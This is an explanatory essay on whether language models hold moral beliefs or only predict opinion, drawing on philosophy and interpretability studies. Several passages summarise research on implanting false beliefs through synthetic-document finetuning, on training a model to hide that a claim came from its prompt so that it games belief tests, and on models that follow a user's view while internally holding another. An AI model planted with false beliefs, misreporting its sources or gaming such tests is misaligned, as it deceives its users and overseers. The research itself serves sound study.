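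For Herrmann and Levinstein, a state can satisfy each criterion to a greater or lesser degree, with no set threshold for belief. The better it satisfies the criteria overall, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief. So the functionalist test may have no yes-or-no answer. A state that guides a model's advice about cruelty but doesn't influence its advice about housing would be a partial moral belief. Many people's moral beliefs may be partial in the same way.

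### The landlord case with numbers

Because the belief and the prediction have different causes, researchers can try to change one without changing the other. They ask the system what share of residents approve of the landlord turning the families away, and how confident it is that turning them away is wrong. They then give it two pieces of news.

Suppose the system first learns that whoever compiled the survey made a clerical error, and that the true approval figure is 30%, not 80%. Its predicted share should fall from 0.8 to 0.3, but a moral belief should barely change. The system then receives an engineer's report that the flats are unsafe, along with evidence that the landlord has been turning everyone away for that reason. The residents don't know this and still think the landlord rejects people for their religion. The moral belief should now change a great deal, while the prediction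 should stay at 0.3.

The table gives illustrative figures for three systems that estimate approval equally well but differ in how they answer the question about wrongness.

| | Survey shows 80% approval | Corrected survey shows 30% | Flats are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated approval, all three systems | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| "Wrong", according to a moral believer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| "Wrong", according to a pure predictor | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
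| "Wrong", according to a believer who defers to opinion | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.1 |

The pure predictor's answer is the share of residents who condemn the landlord, assuming that everyone has a view. The deferring believer has a moral belief but bases it on what others think. Suppose it starts undecided and assumes that a majority judges correctly three times out of four. Its confidence that the landlord acts wrongly is then 0.25 if most residents approve and 0.75 if most condemn. When it learns about the unsafe flats, it stops relying on the residents, because they have been judging something that didn't happen. A believer that deferred blindly would stay at 0.75 and look much like the predictor.

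Psychologists call this kind of result a double dissociation, because each change affects one measurement and leaves the other unchanged. Both halves are necessary because a model that has learned to call all religious discrimination wrong might pass the first by repeating that verdict whatever the survey showed. It would fail the second if it still condemned the landlord after reading the engineer's report.

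The most serious confound is that the system may be predicting the verdict of a different audience. Whoever tells the system about the unsafe flats also knows about them. If the system is predicting that person's verdict, or that of raters who have read the same conversation, its answers could be 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the same as the moral believer's. Researchers could repeat the first step with the suspected audience, for instance by telling the system that they had misreported the raters' views of such landlords. But a prompt may not change what the system learned about its raters in training, and researchers cannot test every possible audience.

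The news can also change the answers for unintended reasons. If approval fell because residents had changed their minds, a moral believer might reasonably suspect that they had learned something about the landlord, so the example uses a clerical error instead. The second piece of news could raise a separate complaint, that the landlord let the flats decay, so the question has to be specifically about turning the families away. A system that is poor at keeping track of who knows what might revise its estimate of approval as well. Researchers would also need to ask the two questions in separate conversations so that one answer doesn't influence the other. They would need to include irrelevant news, such as a correction to the landlord's age, to see how much the answers vary anyway.

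### How deeply a model holds a claim

A model might give the right pattern of answers about the landlord without having a belief that affects much else. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) developed a way to measure belief depth for factual claims in *Believe It or Not*. They implanted 24 false claims in language models and tested whether the models used each claim in related tasks, held on to it when challenged, and represented it internally the way they represent true claims. The claims ranged from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. One was that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F.

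They compared three ways of implanting a claim, mostly in the model Llama 3.3 70B. The first was the best of 20 persuasive prompts. The second was a direct edit to the part of the network that stores a fact. The third, synthetic document finetuning, trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as articles and textbook passages, written as though the claim were true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

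To test the cake claim, the researchers asked the models for things like code for a smart oven, safety rules for a bakery and an estimate of its maintenance budget. Prompted and document-trained models generally used the implanted claims in these tasks, while the edited models did poorly. The researchers then told the models that they had learned something false and should reason from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often gave in, but document-trained models mostly kept their beliefs, except for some of the most absurd ones. A model trained on the gravity claim used the false law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

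The internal evidence depended on which probe the researchers used. An ordinary truth probe classified most implanted claims as true in both prompted and document-trained models, even though the prompted models often abandoned those claims. In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and searched for any single direction in its activations that would separate false from true. The search distinguished most of the false claims from the true ones. It failed for all the false claims about events after the model's original training data ended and for three of the five about earlier events. Its successes don't prove that the model disbelieved the claims, because the invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary text does, and the probe may have detected that.

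Slocum and colleagues did not test moral beliefs, and they list this as a limitation. A moral version of their test would need a claim on which the model has no firm view, such as that it is wrong to sublet a room for more than you pay for it. It would also need two sets of documents, because 40,000 documents that treat profitable subletting as wrong would also teach the model that many writers condemn it. One model should learn from documents in which the practice is wrong but most people accept it, and another from documents in which most people condemn it and the author takes no side. If the first model then advised subtenants that they were owed money back, and the second only predicted complaints, the claim that the practice is wrong would have taken on a different role from the claim that people condemn it.

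The robustness test would need to change as well. Slocum and colleagues count a factual belief as deeper when the model keeps it despite good arguments against it, but refusing to reconsider a moral belief may just be dogmatism. A moral test should check whether the belief resists pressure, such as repeated insistence that everyone disagrees, more than it resists reasons, such as evidence that subletting lets poorer tenants stay in the city.

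Implanted moral beliefs also have no clear standard of comparison. Slocum and colleagues use facts the model learned in ordinary training as their standard of genuine belief. Nobody has an equivalent list of moral claims that a model is known to believe, since whether models believe moral claims is the question at issue.

Developers could also spoil such a test by training models to pass it. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), Sutradhar and Roger trained a model on 10,000 false claims so that it would accept any new claim placed in a special part of its prompt. The model then acted on new claims without mentioning the prompt as its source in 86% of answers to simple questions, compared with 9% for the original model. They also rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt, which raised its scores on several tests. They warn that this makes the scores harder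 to trust, because they had trained the model on the behaviour they were using to measure belief.

### Does the role include effects on the will?

Conceptual-role accounts apply functionalism to the parts of a thought, such as the concept "wrong". On these accounts, a concept gets its content from what it contributes to the role of the thoughts that contain it. On Sinclair's version, two concepts are the same only if replacing one with the other never changes a thought's role. "German Chancellor from 1933 to 1945" and "most evil individual of the 20th century" pick out the same man, but they are different concepts because swapping them changes what follows from a thought about him.

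In a pure predictor, replacing "wrong" with "condemned by the group in question" in every state would not change what causes those states, what the system infers or what it does. In a moral believer, the replacement would make a difference even if the group happened to condemn all and only wrong acts, because the believer could still wonder whether the group is mistaken.

In *Conceptual Role Accounts of Meaning in Metaethics*, Chrisman sketches a few connections that might make up the role of "wrong". Someone who believes that an act causes unnecessary suffering tends to conclude that it is wrong, and someone who believes an act is right concludes that it is not wrong. Someone who believes an act is wrong tends to intend not to do it and to prefer that others not do it. These last two connections affect the will, so an indifferent machine would lack them. Internalists and externalists would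 then disagree about whether the machine also lacks the concept.

Sinclair argues that the only plausible conceptual-role accounts of moral concepts include connections to desire-like states. He also argues that moral concepts with such a role can't plausibly refer to properties in the world, which would leave the accuracy criterion with nothing to measure. *Conceptual role semantics for moral terms* (2001) also ties the meaning of moral terms to practical reasoning, the kind that ends in a decision, but holds that this role can determine which property, if any, a term stands for.

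Chrisman describes an alternative that suits externalists better, which is that the role might consist of what a judgement commits someone to, whatever they are inclined to do. Thinking an act is wrong commits someone to not doing it, whereas thinking it is frequent doesn't commit them to anything. An amoralist has the commitment and ignores it. A machine could then have the concept of wrongness without any motivation, provided it treated the wrongness of an act as a reason against doing it. A functionalist would have difficulty testing for this role, because experiments can show what a system tends to infer but not what it ought to infer.

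Any requirement that a moral belief affect the will would have to be conditional, because someone can believe that a landlord in 1850 acted wrongly when nothing can be done about it now. The requirement would also have to exclude effects that merely accompany moral talk. Chrisman notes, for example, that a role account needs some way to exclude connections that come from politeness. A model's habit of adding that a topic is sensitive is probably one of these effects.

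Researchers could measure the will separately by adding a third question to the landlord experiment, asking whether the system would draft a letter turning away the next family. If it agrees in 5% of trials when the survey shows 80% approval, 5% after the correction and 90% once it learns that the flats are unsafe, its conduct follows its verdict and not public opinion. If its verdict changed as a moral believer's should but its willingness to write the letter stayed at 90% throughout, it would resemble Patrick, who agrees that he ought to help but can't be bothered. Internalists and externalists would classify that result differently but could agree on the measurements.

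### When the state exists but the measurement misses it

All of these tests depend on measuring a system's confidence. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024), Keeling and Street argue that models could plausibly have degrees of confidence that our methods fail to detect. A system might therefore have a moral belief about the landlord and still produce a meaningless row in the table.

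Temperature is one of the user's settings that distort agreement among repeated answers. A model gives each possible next word a score, and the temperature affects how it converts the scores into probabilities. If there are only two possible answers and their scores differ by 2, the likelier one has a probability of about 88% at temperature 1, 98% at temperature 0.5 and 73% at temperature 2. Keeling and Street accept that temperature 1, which is typical in training, may be a natural choice, but even then they see no positive reason to think that the frequency of an answer equals the model's confidence in it.

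Another method uses the probabilities of the words directly. Hofweber and colleagues propose adding up the probability of every way of saying yes to a question and dividing it by the total for yes and no together:

confidence = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no" ignores every other reply. This matters for moral questions because a post-trained model may avoid answering them. Suppose the probability is 0.27 for "yes", 0.03 for "no" and 0.70 for replies such as "it depends". The formula gives 0.9, although the model would usually answer neither "yes" nor "no". Keeling and Street object that replies such as "probably" and "unsure" also express an attitude to the claim, and no one knows how to combine them with "yes" and "no" into one number. Rewording the question can also change the probabilities.

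The double dissociation is less exposed to these problems than a single measurement, because it depends on changes. If the researchers keep the temperature and wording fixed, even a distorted scale can show that one answer changed and the other didn't, though not what kind of state changed. Keeling and Street point out that a probe could predict which claims are true by detecting a model's desires, if those happened to line up with the truth. A probe for wrongness might likewise be detecting an aversion to certain acts. Expressivists would not object to this, since they think a moral judgement is something like an aversion.

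More recent work eases the general worry for factual questions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat each answer as a noisy sign of one hidden degree of belief. They tested a range of models in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each area had 500 cases, with 16 prompts about each case. Some prompts asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision or offered a bet. For the most capable models, a single number inferred from some of the answers predicted the others well, ranking pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. In the best models, one stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of the full set of answers. Weaker models were much less consistent.

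Confidence also varied between runs of the same model. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times from the start, and the line of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities the models then gave. A fair test of the landlord case would therefore need many runs, and the model might reach a moral belief in only some of them.

The method doesn't need an answer key, so researchers could use it on moral questions. They would ask the system for verdicts, advice and predictions of opinion about many acts, including popular but harmful ones. Smolin and Wilder found that a second hidden number did not improve their predictions about factual cases. In the moral version, it should help if the system both holds moral beliefs and predicts people's moral opinions. One number should then vary with the facts about each act and predict the system's verdicts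 and advice, while the other should vary with survey results. If a single number that tracked the survey results predicted all the answers, the system would appear to be only predicting opinion.

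## What have researchers found inside language models when they judge conduct?

We can't tell from a model's answers alone which internal state produced them. Researchers can look for that state directly in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They record a model's internal states as it processes a sentence, alter some of them, and check whether the verdict changes.

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, did this with 14 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They point out that a prompt like "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" is about morality, calls for a judgement of somebody's conduct, and contains the word "morally". A part of the model that affects whether the next word is "justified" or "wrong" could be responding to any of these.

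To tell them apart, Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of short phrases that differ by a word or so. In one moral pair, someone comforts or mocks a crying child at the playground. Other pairs concern prudence (inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip), etiquette (greeting or avoiding the host at a party), taste (trimming or hacking the hedges of a historic mansion) and evidence (verifying or trusting a surprising statistic before citing it). The remaining pairs are descriptive and involve nobody's conduct, such as a harvest after steady rain or after drought. Five annotators who didn't know the purpose of each pair rated 242 pairs. The researchers kept 227: 80 moral, 107 involving another norm and 40 descriptive.

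Each model completed every phrase twice, once with "is morally" at the end and once with just "is". The score was the total probability of 14 favourable next words, such as "acceptable" and "good", minus that of 14 unfavourable ones. If comforting the child scored 0.4 and mocking it scored −0.3, the model's preference for comforting would be 0.7.

### Copying activity between prompts

The search centred on attention heads, small units that bring information from earlier words to the word the model is processing. The smallest Llama model has 512 of them. Researchers can test a head by activation patching, which means running the model on the phrase about mocking the child while replacing that head's output with its output from the phrase about comforting. If the model's answer becomes more favourable, the head carries some of the difference between the two verdicts.

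Comparing these effects directly is misleading. In the smallest Llama model, almost every head had a larger effect on moral pairs than on pairs about neutral matters such as the weather, and the difference was significant for 442 of the 512 heads. Liga and colleagues therefore divided each head's effect by the sum of all heads' effects on the same pair. If a head moves the score by 0.03 and the movements from all heads add up to 0.30, its share is 10%.

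The researchers chose ten heads in each model using a separate set of moral pairs, then measured those heads' share on the new pairs. With "morally" in the prompt, the share on moral pairs divided by the share on pairs about other norms was 1.00 across the 14 models, with a 97.5% confidence interval from 0.92 to 1.07. Without the word, the ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96). Before running the models, they decided to treat any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as no meaningful difference. The heads don't respond only to the word "morally", since without it they still carried four to five times the share of ten random heads.

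So these models use the same attention heads to judge mocking a child and snubbing a host. That alone isn't evidence that they lack moral beliefs. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people judge morality with a separate faculty or a general capacity for evaluating conduct, and people would have moral beliefs either way.

These heads also respond to luck, which makes it harder to call them moral. When the phrase was about winning or losing a raffle and the prompt didn't contain "morally", the heads carried the same share as they did for prudence or etiquette. Someone who believes the landlord acts wrongly infers that the landlord owes the families an apology, but nobody owes an apology for a lost raffle. So the heads supply at most one part of a moral belief.

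### Removing the components

Patching shows that a head can shift a verdict. To measure how much the models depend on the heads, Liga and colleagues replaced the outputs of all ten with their averages, which removes whatever they contribute to a particular case. With "morally" in the prompt, this reduced the preference by a median of 23% on moral pairs and 28% on pairs about other norms.

They then tried 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark by other researchers. Half describe acceptable acts, such as training an enormous dog to shake hands, and half describe unacceptable ones, such as smothering a crying baby. The heads clearly help cause the verdicts, since removing them reduced the difference between the two groups by 37 to 39%, depending on the prompt. Removing ten random heads reduced it by 1 to 3%.

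The evidence is weaker for choices. When the models had to pick between two acts labelled A and B, removing the heads did more damage than removing any of the random sets in only six or seven of the 14 models. The experiments also gave the post-trained models plain text to complete instead of a conversation, so it is unknown what role the heads play when these models give ordinary advice.

### Reading features

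Other researchers look for moral concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent a model's internal state as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. A feature that activates on prompts about theft and cruelty may seem to correspond to a concept of wrongness.

Liga and colleagues tested 14 such dictionaries, built on seven of the models. In each, they took the features that had separated moral from neutral prompts and measured their activity on the new pairs. When the prompt ended in "morally", the features were 70 to 99% as active on descriptive phrases, such as the one about the harvest, as on moral ones. Without the word, their activity on moral phrases fell to between 1 and 33% of its former level. Most of these supposed moral features were responding to the word "morally". The dictionaries captured little of what changed between the two versions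 of a pair, so the models could still have moral features elsewhere.

The models do have information about which standard is at stake. After seeing five examples, they completed phrases ending in "is a matter of" by choosing among words for the five standards. Their most probable answer matched the annotators' standard 81 to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This information goes beyond topic, since a classifier using the models' internal states could usually tell driving off without fastening a child's seatbelt, a moral matter, from doing so without fastening one's own, a matter of prudence.

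But this information has little effect on the verdict. Liga and colleagues looked for the direction that carries it, a pattern across the model's internal numbers that can be stronger or weaker. In seven of the eight models they tested, removing that direction or replacing it with the direction for another standard weakened the preference on moral pairs by 2 to 11%, and weakened other preferences less or not at all. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar gap between information and behaviour in agents in a simple grid world.

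### How moral concepts are arranged

Two further studies use Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into kinds such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They found a direction for care, for example, by averaging a model's internal states over scenarios about care and subtracting the average over scenarios about other concerns. They also used breaches of mere convention as a further control. They measured how strongly the directions appeared when the models read Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern.

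The directions distinguished the concerns in a way that matched human judgements. Adding a direction to a model's internal state shifted its moral answers predictably. The structure was already present after pretraining, and post-training altered parts of it.

Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that models do more than "moral mimicry". It is good evidence against one sort of mimicry, copying moral phrases without having organised concepts. But it doesn't count against moral prediction, because a system that forecasts how people will judge a post needs to tell a complaint about disloyalty from one about cruelty, and would do best if it grouped such complaints as people do.

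Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, tested whether the concerns have anything in common inside small base models. The study used six probes, one for each of the five concerns and one for liberty, each trained to tell moral sentences from neutral sentences of similar form. The similarity between two probes' directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. It averaged 0.26 for the moral probes and 0.013 for six probes of non-moral properties such as tense and topic. Moral concerns therefore have something in common inside these models. It might be emotional charge, since a sentence about betrayal is also more upsetting than its neutral counterpart, and the study did not include the control that would rule this out.

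The shared component formed within the first few thousand steps of pretraining, before any human rater was involved, so learning to predict text is enough to produce it.

Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. The directions for the two conflicting concerns accounted for only about 12% of a dilemma's direction, compared with about 4% for unrelated pairs of concerns. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents the tension itself and not a judgement it has already reached. The method doesn't fully support this conclusion, because the probes compared dilemmas with neutral text rather than right acts with wrong ones, and so could not have detected such a judgement even if the model had made one.

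### When moral value leaks into grammar and prices

A moral belief should affect only some of a system's other judgements. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, found that many models do not keep moral judgements separate from unrelated ones. They wrote sentences about 17 acts, from donating a kidney to selling counterfeit cancer medication, each with four levels of grammatical error. A second set of sentences included a cheap or expensive object in the background. Human raters' judgements of grammar and morality were almost uncorrelated.

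Qwen2.5 7B rated the grammar of sentences on a scale from −10 to 10. It gave −3.77 to a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to one about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages. The commercial models in the study did much better on grammar, but some had a similar problem with prices. GPT-5.4 nano's estimates of objects' economic value correlated at 0.46 with people's moral ratings of the acts, although the acts had no bearing on what the objects cost.

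To test the cause, Cho and colleagues found a direction inside the model that separated virtuous from harmful acts, and reversed it while the model rated prices. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between the model's ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Grammar ratings also improved, so the moral direction had been interfering with both kinds of rating.

Believing that it is wrong to sell fake cancer drugs is no reason to think a nearby clock is worth less. In the affected models, the state that tracks moral value influences behaviour, but it also has effects that no moral belief should have, so it fits the functionalist test poorly. The interference ran mostly from moral value to other judgments, and the models' moral ratings stayed close to human ones regardless of grammar or price. This is roughly what one would expect if models use shared machinery to judge many kinds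 of goodness, as Liga and colleagues found.

### Wrong, or what people call wrong?

The experiments bear most directly on use, one of the functionalist test's four criteria, because they show that certain internal states help produce moral verdicts. They don't show what those states are about. Liga and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four of the five annotators agreed on which version was better, so in every pair the worse act is also the one that people would condemn.

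Half of the models studied were base models, trained only to predict text. A head that helps such a model complete "Mocking a crying child at the playground is" might equally carry the information that mocking the child is wrong or that writers call it wrong. Post-training changed little about how the effect was divided among the heads, so the same uncertainty applies to a post-trained model's verdicts.

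For factual questions, researchers can study cases where popular opinion is wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested models on common misconceptions, where they often give the popular wrong answer confidently. Methods based on the models' output scored 0.44 to 0.64 at detecting correct answers, while probes of their internal states scored 0.80 to 0.94. So a model can contain information about the truth that doesn't appear in its output. But *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the "truth" that models encode as consistency with the majority of their training examples, which is much closer to popular opinion.

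Researchers trained the successful probes on answers marked correct or incorrect, and no such list exists for acts that are popular but wrong. They can train a moral probe on easy cases and apply it to contested ones, but it may not detect the same thing in both.

In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) trained probes on uncontroversial acts, such as lying to a supervisor about being sick. The probes distinguished acceptable from unacceptable acts about 99% of the time, and accuracy stayed high when the researchers prompted Llama 3.1 8B to respond as an American liberal or conservative. They then applied the same probes to contested acts on topics such as abortion and gun ownership. For acts that conservatives tend to endorse, the median probability of "acceptable" was 3 to 21% under the liberal persona and 67 to 97% under the conservative one, depending on the type of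 probe.

One explanation is that the probes detect a moral prediction, the model's estimate of what the person it is playing would say. Another is that the model takes on that person's moral beliefs for the length of the conversation. That would be an odd way for a belief to change, since a one-sentence instruction gives no reason to think better of gun ownership.

Role-play had much less effect when Sturgeon and colleagues probed for settled facts that historical figures got wrong. They found a larger shift, 0.28 on the scale from false to true, in a version of Llama that training had made broadly malicious. The claims that moved most denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people who committed them. Training, unlike a prompt, may therefore change more than what a model says, though a truth probe can't show whether the model's moral views changed too.

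### A model's own view and other people's

A model that holds moral beliefs and also predicts opinion must distinguish between them. Some evidence suggests that models can do this with facts. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), researchers trained separate probes on attention heads to read what a character in a story believes and what is true given the whole story. The paper treats the second as the model's own belief. Probes could read both from some of the same heads.

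*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) identifies attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B that track whether a character's belief differs from the facts. The same heads track whether a photograph is out of date, so they seem to detect any mismatch between a representation and the world, not only false beliefs. To judge that most residents approve of the landlord although the landlord acts wrongly, a model would need to detect a mismatch between opinion and wrongness. Whether it would use the same heads is untested.

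According to *Silent Dissent* (2026), agents that change their answer to match a unanimous majority still represent the premise behind their original answer.

*Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment on moral questions. The researchers gave six models 220 contested questions, including 50 moral dilemmas such as whether to report fraud despite a confidentiality agreement. They first forced each model to choose a side several times and treated its usual choice as its position. In separate conversations, a user who leaned one way asked for help thinking the question through.

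In the three open-weight models, a probe could detect whether the user's side matched the model's. On public policy, Ministral 14B followed the user's lean almost perfectly, yet the probe identified the model's own side with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%. When the researchers pushed the internal state against the model's side, Qwen3.8-27B's average reply moved from 1.29 to −1.76 on a scale from −4 to 4, where positive numbers favour the model's own side. A random push of the same size did not reverse the replies. Models told to argue for an assigned side kept doing so under the same push, so the state affects some kinds of reply and not others.

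These models evidently contain a verdict that differs from the user's and can influence the advice they give, so they are not only predicting what the user thinks. But Pradhan and colleagues define "position" as a forced choice, not a belief. A model that always chose the side it predicted most people, or its raters, would favour could produce the same results.

### The control that is still missing

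A useful experiment would be to ask a model both "Is it wrong?" and "Would most people say it is wrong?" about the same acts, using acts on which its answers differ. Researchers would then find the internal states behind each answer and alter them one at a time. No published study appears to have done this. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* compared models' judgments of what is right with their predictions of behaviour, but it examined only their answers, not their internal states.

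In the landlord case, researchers would first find the direction that carries the model's estimate of how many people condemn such refusals. They would strengthen it and ask both questions again. If the model only predicts public opinion, both answers should move towards condemnation. If it has a moral belief that doesn't rest on opinion, only the answer about most people should move. They would then alter the state behind "wrong" and check whether the estimate of opinion stays the same. This again tests for a double dissociation, but by changing the states directly instead of giving the model news.

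If a model uses some of the same components to judge whether an act is wrong and to predict whether people will call it wrong, that is little evidence that it treats the two questions as one. A person uses the same concept of wrongness to think "this is wrong" and "my neighbours believe this is wrong". Models may do something similar with facts, since *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) traces the difference between belief and reality to how a model routes information through a common slot. The important test is whether one answer can change without the other.

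Researchers also need to control for wording, because the second question contains the phrase "most people", and some components may respond to that phrase just as the supposed moral features responded to "morally". They could ask the same two questions about etiquette and about common misconceptions, such as the idea that we use only a tenth of our brains. The misconceptions would be a good place to start, because researchers know the right answer and can check that the method separates truth from opinion. They should also identify the states using one set of acts and test them on another, since Liga and colleagues showed that components look more specialised on the examples used to select them.

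Even after a clean result, the state behind "wrong" could follow the verdicts of another group, such as the raters. A third question about the raters might not settle this, because the model may have learned to predict their verdicts without representing them as a group.

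## When does a system's behaviour justify interpreting it as a moral believer?

To find out whether a neighbour thinks the landlord acts wrongly, we listen to what the neighbour says, watch what they do, and settle on the account of their opinions that makes the most sense of it all. Interpretationists hold that having a belief consists in fitting such an account. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) explains that, on this view, people have beliefs and desires because the hypothesis that they do explains their behaviour well, including what they would do in situations that never arise. For interpretationists, people's inner workings and conscious experience don't matter.

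If interpretationists are right, experiments on a model's internals are useful only for working out how it would behave. We then have to ask which behaviour would make "it believes the landlord acts wrongly" a better interpretation than "it is reporting what people think".

### Interpreting a stranger

Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett developed the main versions of interpretationism. Davidson imagined an interpreter among speakers of an unknown language, who can't tell what the speakers mean without knowing what they believe, and vice versa. His solution was a principle of charity, by which the interpreter assumes that the speakers are mostly consistent and mostly right about what is in front of them, and translates accordingly. Dennett treats a system as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs and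 desires. If this method predicts the system's behaviour reliably and in detail, he counts the system as a believer.

An interpreter has to ascribe beliefs and desires together. Suppose an AI system that handles the landlord's post declines to write a refusal letter. It may believe that the refusals are wrong and want to avoid taking part in wrongdoing. It may predict that its raters would disapprove and want their approval. Or it may think the letter is illegal and want to keep the landlord out of court. This one act is consistent with all three explanations, so the interpreter needs to see much more behaviour and to have some standard for which combinations of belief and desire are reasonable.

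In *Normative Reference Magnets*, Williams explains why consistency is too weak a standard. Suppose an interpretation only has to make a person's degrees of confidence obey the laws of probability, and have the person update on evidence and choose the available option they most want. Lewis showed that absurd interpretations can pass this test. For any sensible interpretation of a person, another fits their behaviour equally well. It gives them the same attitudes to a small bubble of space and time around them, but no opinions or wishes about anything outside it.

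Lewis therefore also required an interpretation to make people's beliefs and desires reasonable in content. Williams takes this to mean that the correct interpretation is the one on which a person responds best to good reasons. For example, someone who has seen 500 emeralds, all green, has reason to believe that all emeralds are green. They have no comparable reason to believe that all emeralds are "grue", meaning green if first observed before some future date and blue otherwise. So although their experience fits both beliefs, the interpreter should ascribe the first.

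### How interpretation gives "wrong" its meaning

Williams applies this account to the concept of wrongness. In an imaginary society called Utilitas, people blame anyone who produces less pleasure than they could have. In another, Kantopia, they blame anyone who acts on a principle they couldn't want everyone to follow. The two societies disagree about whether someone may kill an innocent person to save many others. This looks like a real disagreement, which requires both societies to attribute the same property to an act when they call it wrong.

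According to Williams, people who define "wrong" differently can still be talking about the same property, because their concepts have the same connection to blame. In Williams's example, Sally has a concept W. She judges that Harry's cheating in an exam is W, so she blames him for it. She judges that his tactical voting is not W, so she doesn't blame him for that. If W means "wrong", both reactions are reasonable. If it means "fails to maximise pleasure", her blame is less reasonable, assuming that failing to maximise pleasure isn't in itself a reason for blame. If it means "deceptive in pursuit of self-interest", her refusal to blame Harry for his vote makes little sense, because the vote might be wrong in some other way. So the best interpretation is that W means "wrong", even if Sally is a utilitarian who would define it as failing to maximise pleasure.

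We can test "condemned by most people" as a reading of "wrong" in the same way. If a system blames people directly because it judges their acts "wrong", charity favours taking the word at face value, since unpopularity alone is a poor reason to blame anyone. Even if the system calls an act wrong in exactly those cases where most people condemn it, we would then interpret it as a moral believer with a crude theory, on which the majority is always right. A pure predictor that judges an act "wrong" goes on to forecast angry letters and lost council seats but never blames anyone, so "condemned by most people" is the better reading of its word.

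On Williams's account, what a system does with its verdicts matters more than which acts it condemns. A rival account that philosophers often attribute to Lewis assigns the meanings that make most of what a speaker says true, with a preference for properties that are basic in some serious science. If public condemnation is such a property in sociology, a system whose verdicts tracked it closely would mean "publicly condemned" by "wrong", whatever it did with those verdicts. Williams objects that the rival account would also misinterpret a society of egoists, who think an act is wrong if it fails to serve the agent's own interests. Self-interest may well be basic in economics, so the account implies that the egoists are only talking about self-interest. In that case they couldn't be mistaken about morality, though egoists seem to be.

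Williams's argument is difficult to apply to a machine. Williams treats blame as an emotion, and whether a language model can blame anyone is as disputed as whether it can believe anything. But the argument can use a different connection, such as a preference that Harry not cheat, which a system's choices could show. The argument also assumes everyone has reason to respond to wrongness, whatever their aims. Peter Railton and Richard Boyd think moral reasons depend on aims deeply rooted in human nature. Williams can adapt the argument to their view, but it would then apply only to agents with those aims, which might exclude an AI system. Dogramaci (2021), who defends the existence of moral facts, criticises Williams's use of this theory to show that moral disagreement is real.

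### Superficialism and quasi-belief

Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* defends superficialism, a broader view that includes Davidson's and Dennett's. It holds that whether someone believes something depends only on fairly observable facts about them, not on how their mind works underneath. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous tends to say so, refuses to wear them, feels revolted at the sight of them and thinks less of a friend's taste if the friend buys a pair. If a block of balsa wood could always behave like such a person, a superficialist who counts only behaviour would have to say it had the belief.

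Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is someone who acts and reacts as extraverts do, whatever brain mechanism is responsible. His own version of superficialism also counts conscious feelings among the relevant facts, so a system with no experiences could be at most an in-between case of belief. Because people may never agree on which machines are conscious, he proposes the term "belief*" for belief without the conscious part. A language model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if, among other things, it consistently says so when asked and often relies on that fact when answering other questions.

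In the landlord case, the system would have to call the refusals wrong whenever someone asked, and treat them as wrong when it drafted a lettings policy or advised a family who had been turned away. A pure predictor could easily give consistent answers. It could also draft a policy that looked right if the task required only a good forecast of opinion.

David Chalmers introduced a similar term, "quasi-belief", which he uses in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. A system quasi-believes something if an interpreter could make sense of its behaviour by ascribing that belief to it. Interpretationists would count this as belief, but Chalmers offers it only as a definition, so people who reject interpretationism can use the term too. The definition leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs, so anyone who says that language models have *only* quasi-beliefs needs a separate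 argument for that claim.

Even someone who ascribes only quasi-beliefs to the landlord's system has to decide whether it quasi-believes that the landlord acts wrongly or only that most people would say so.

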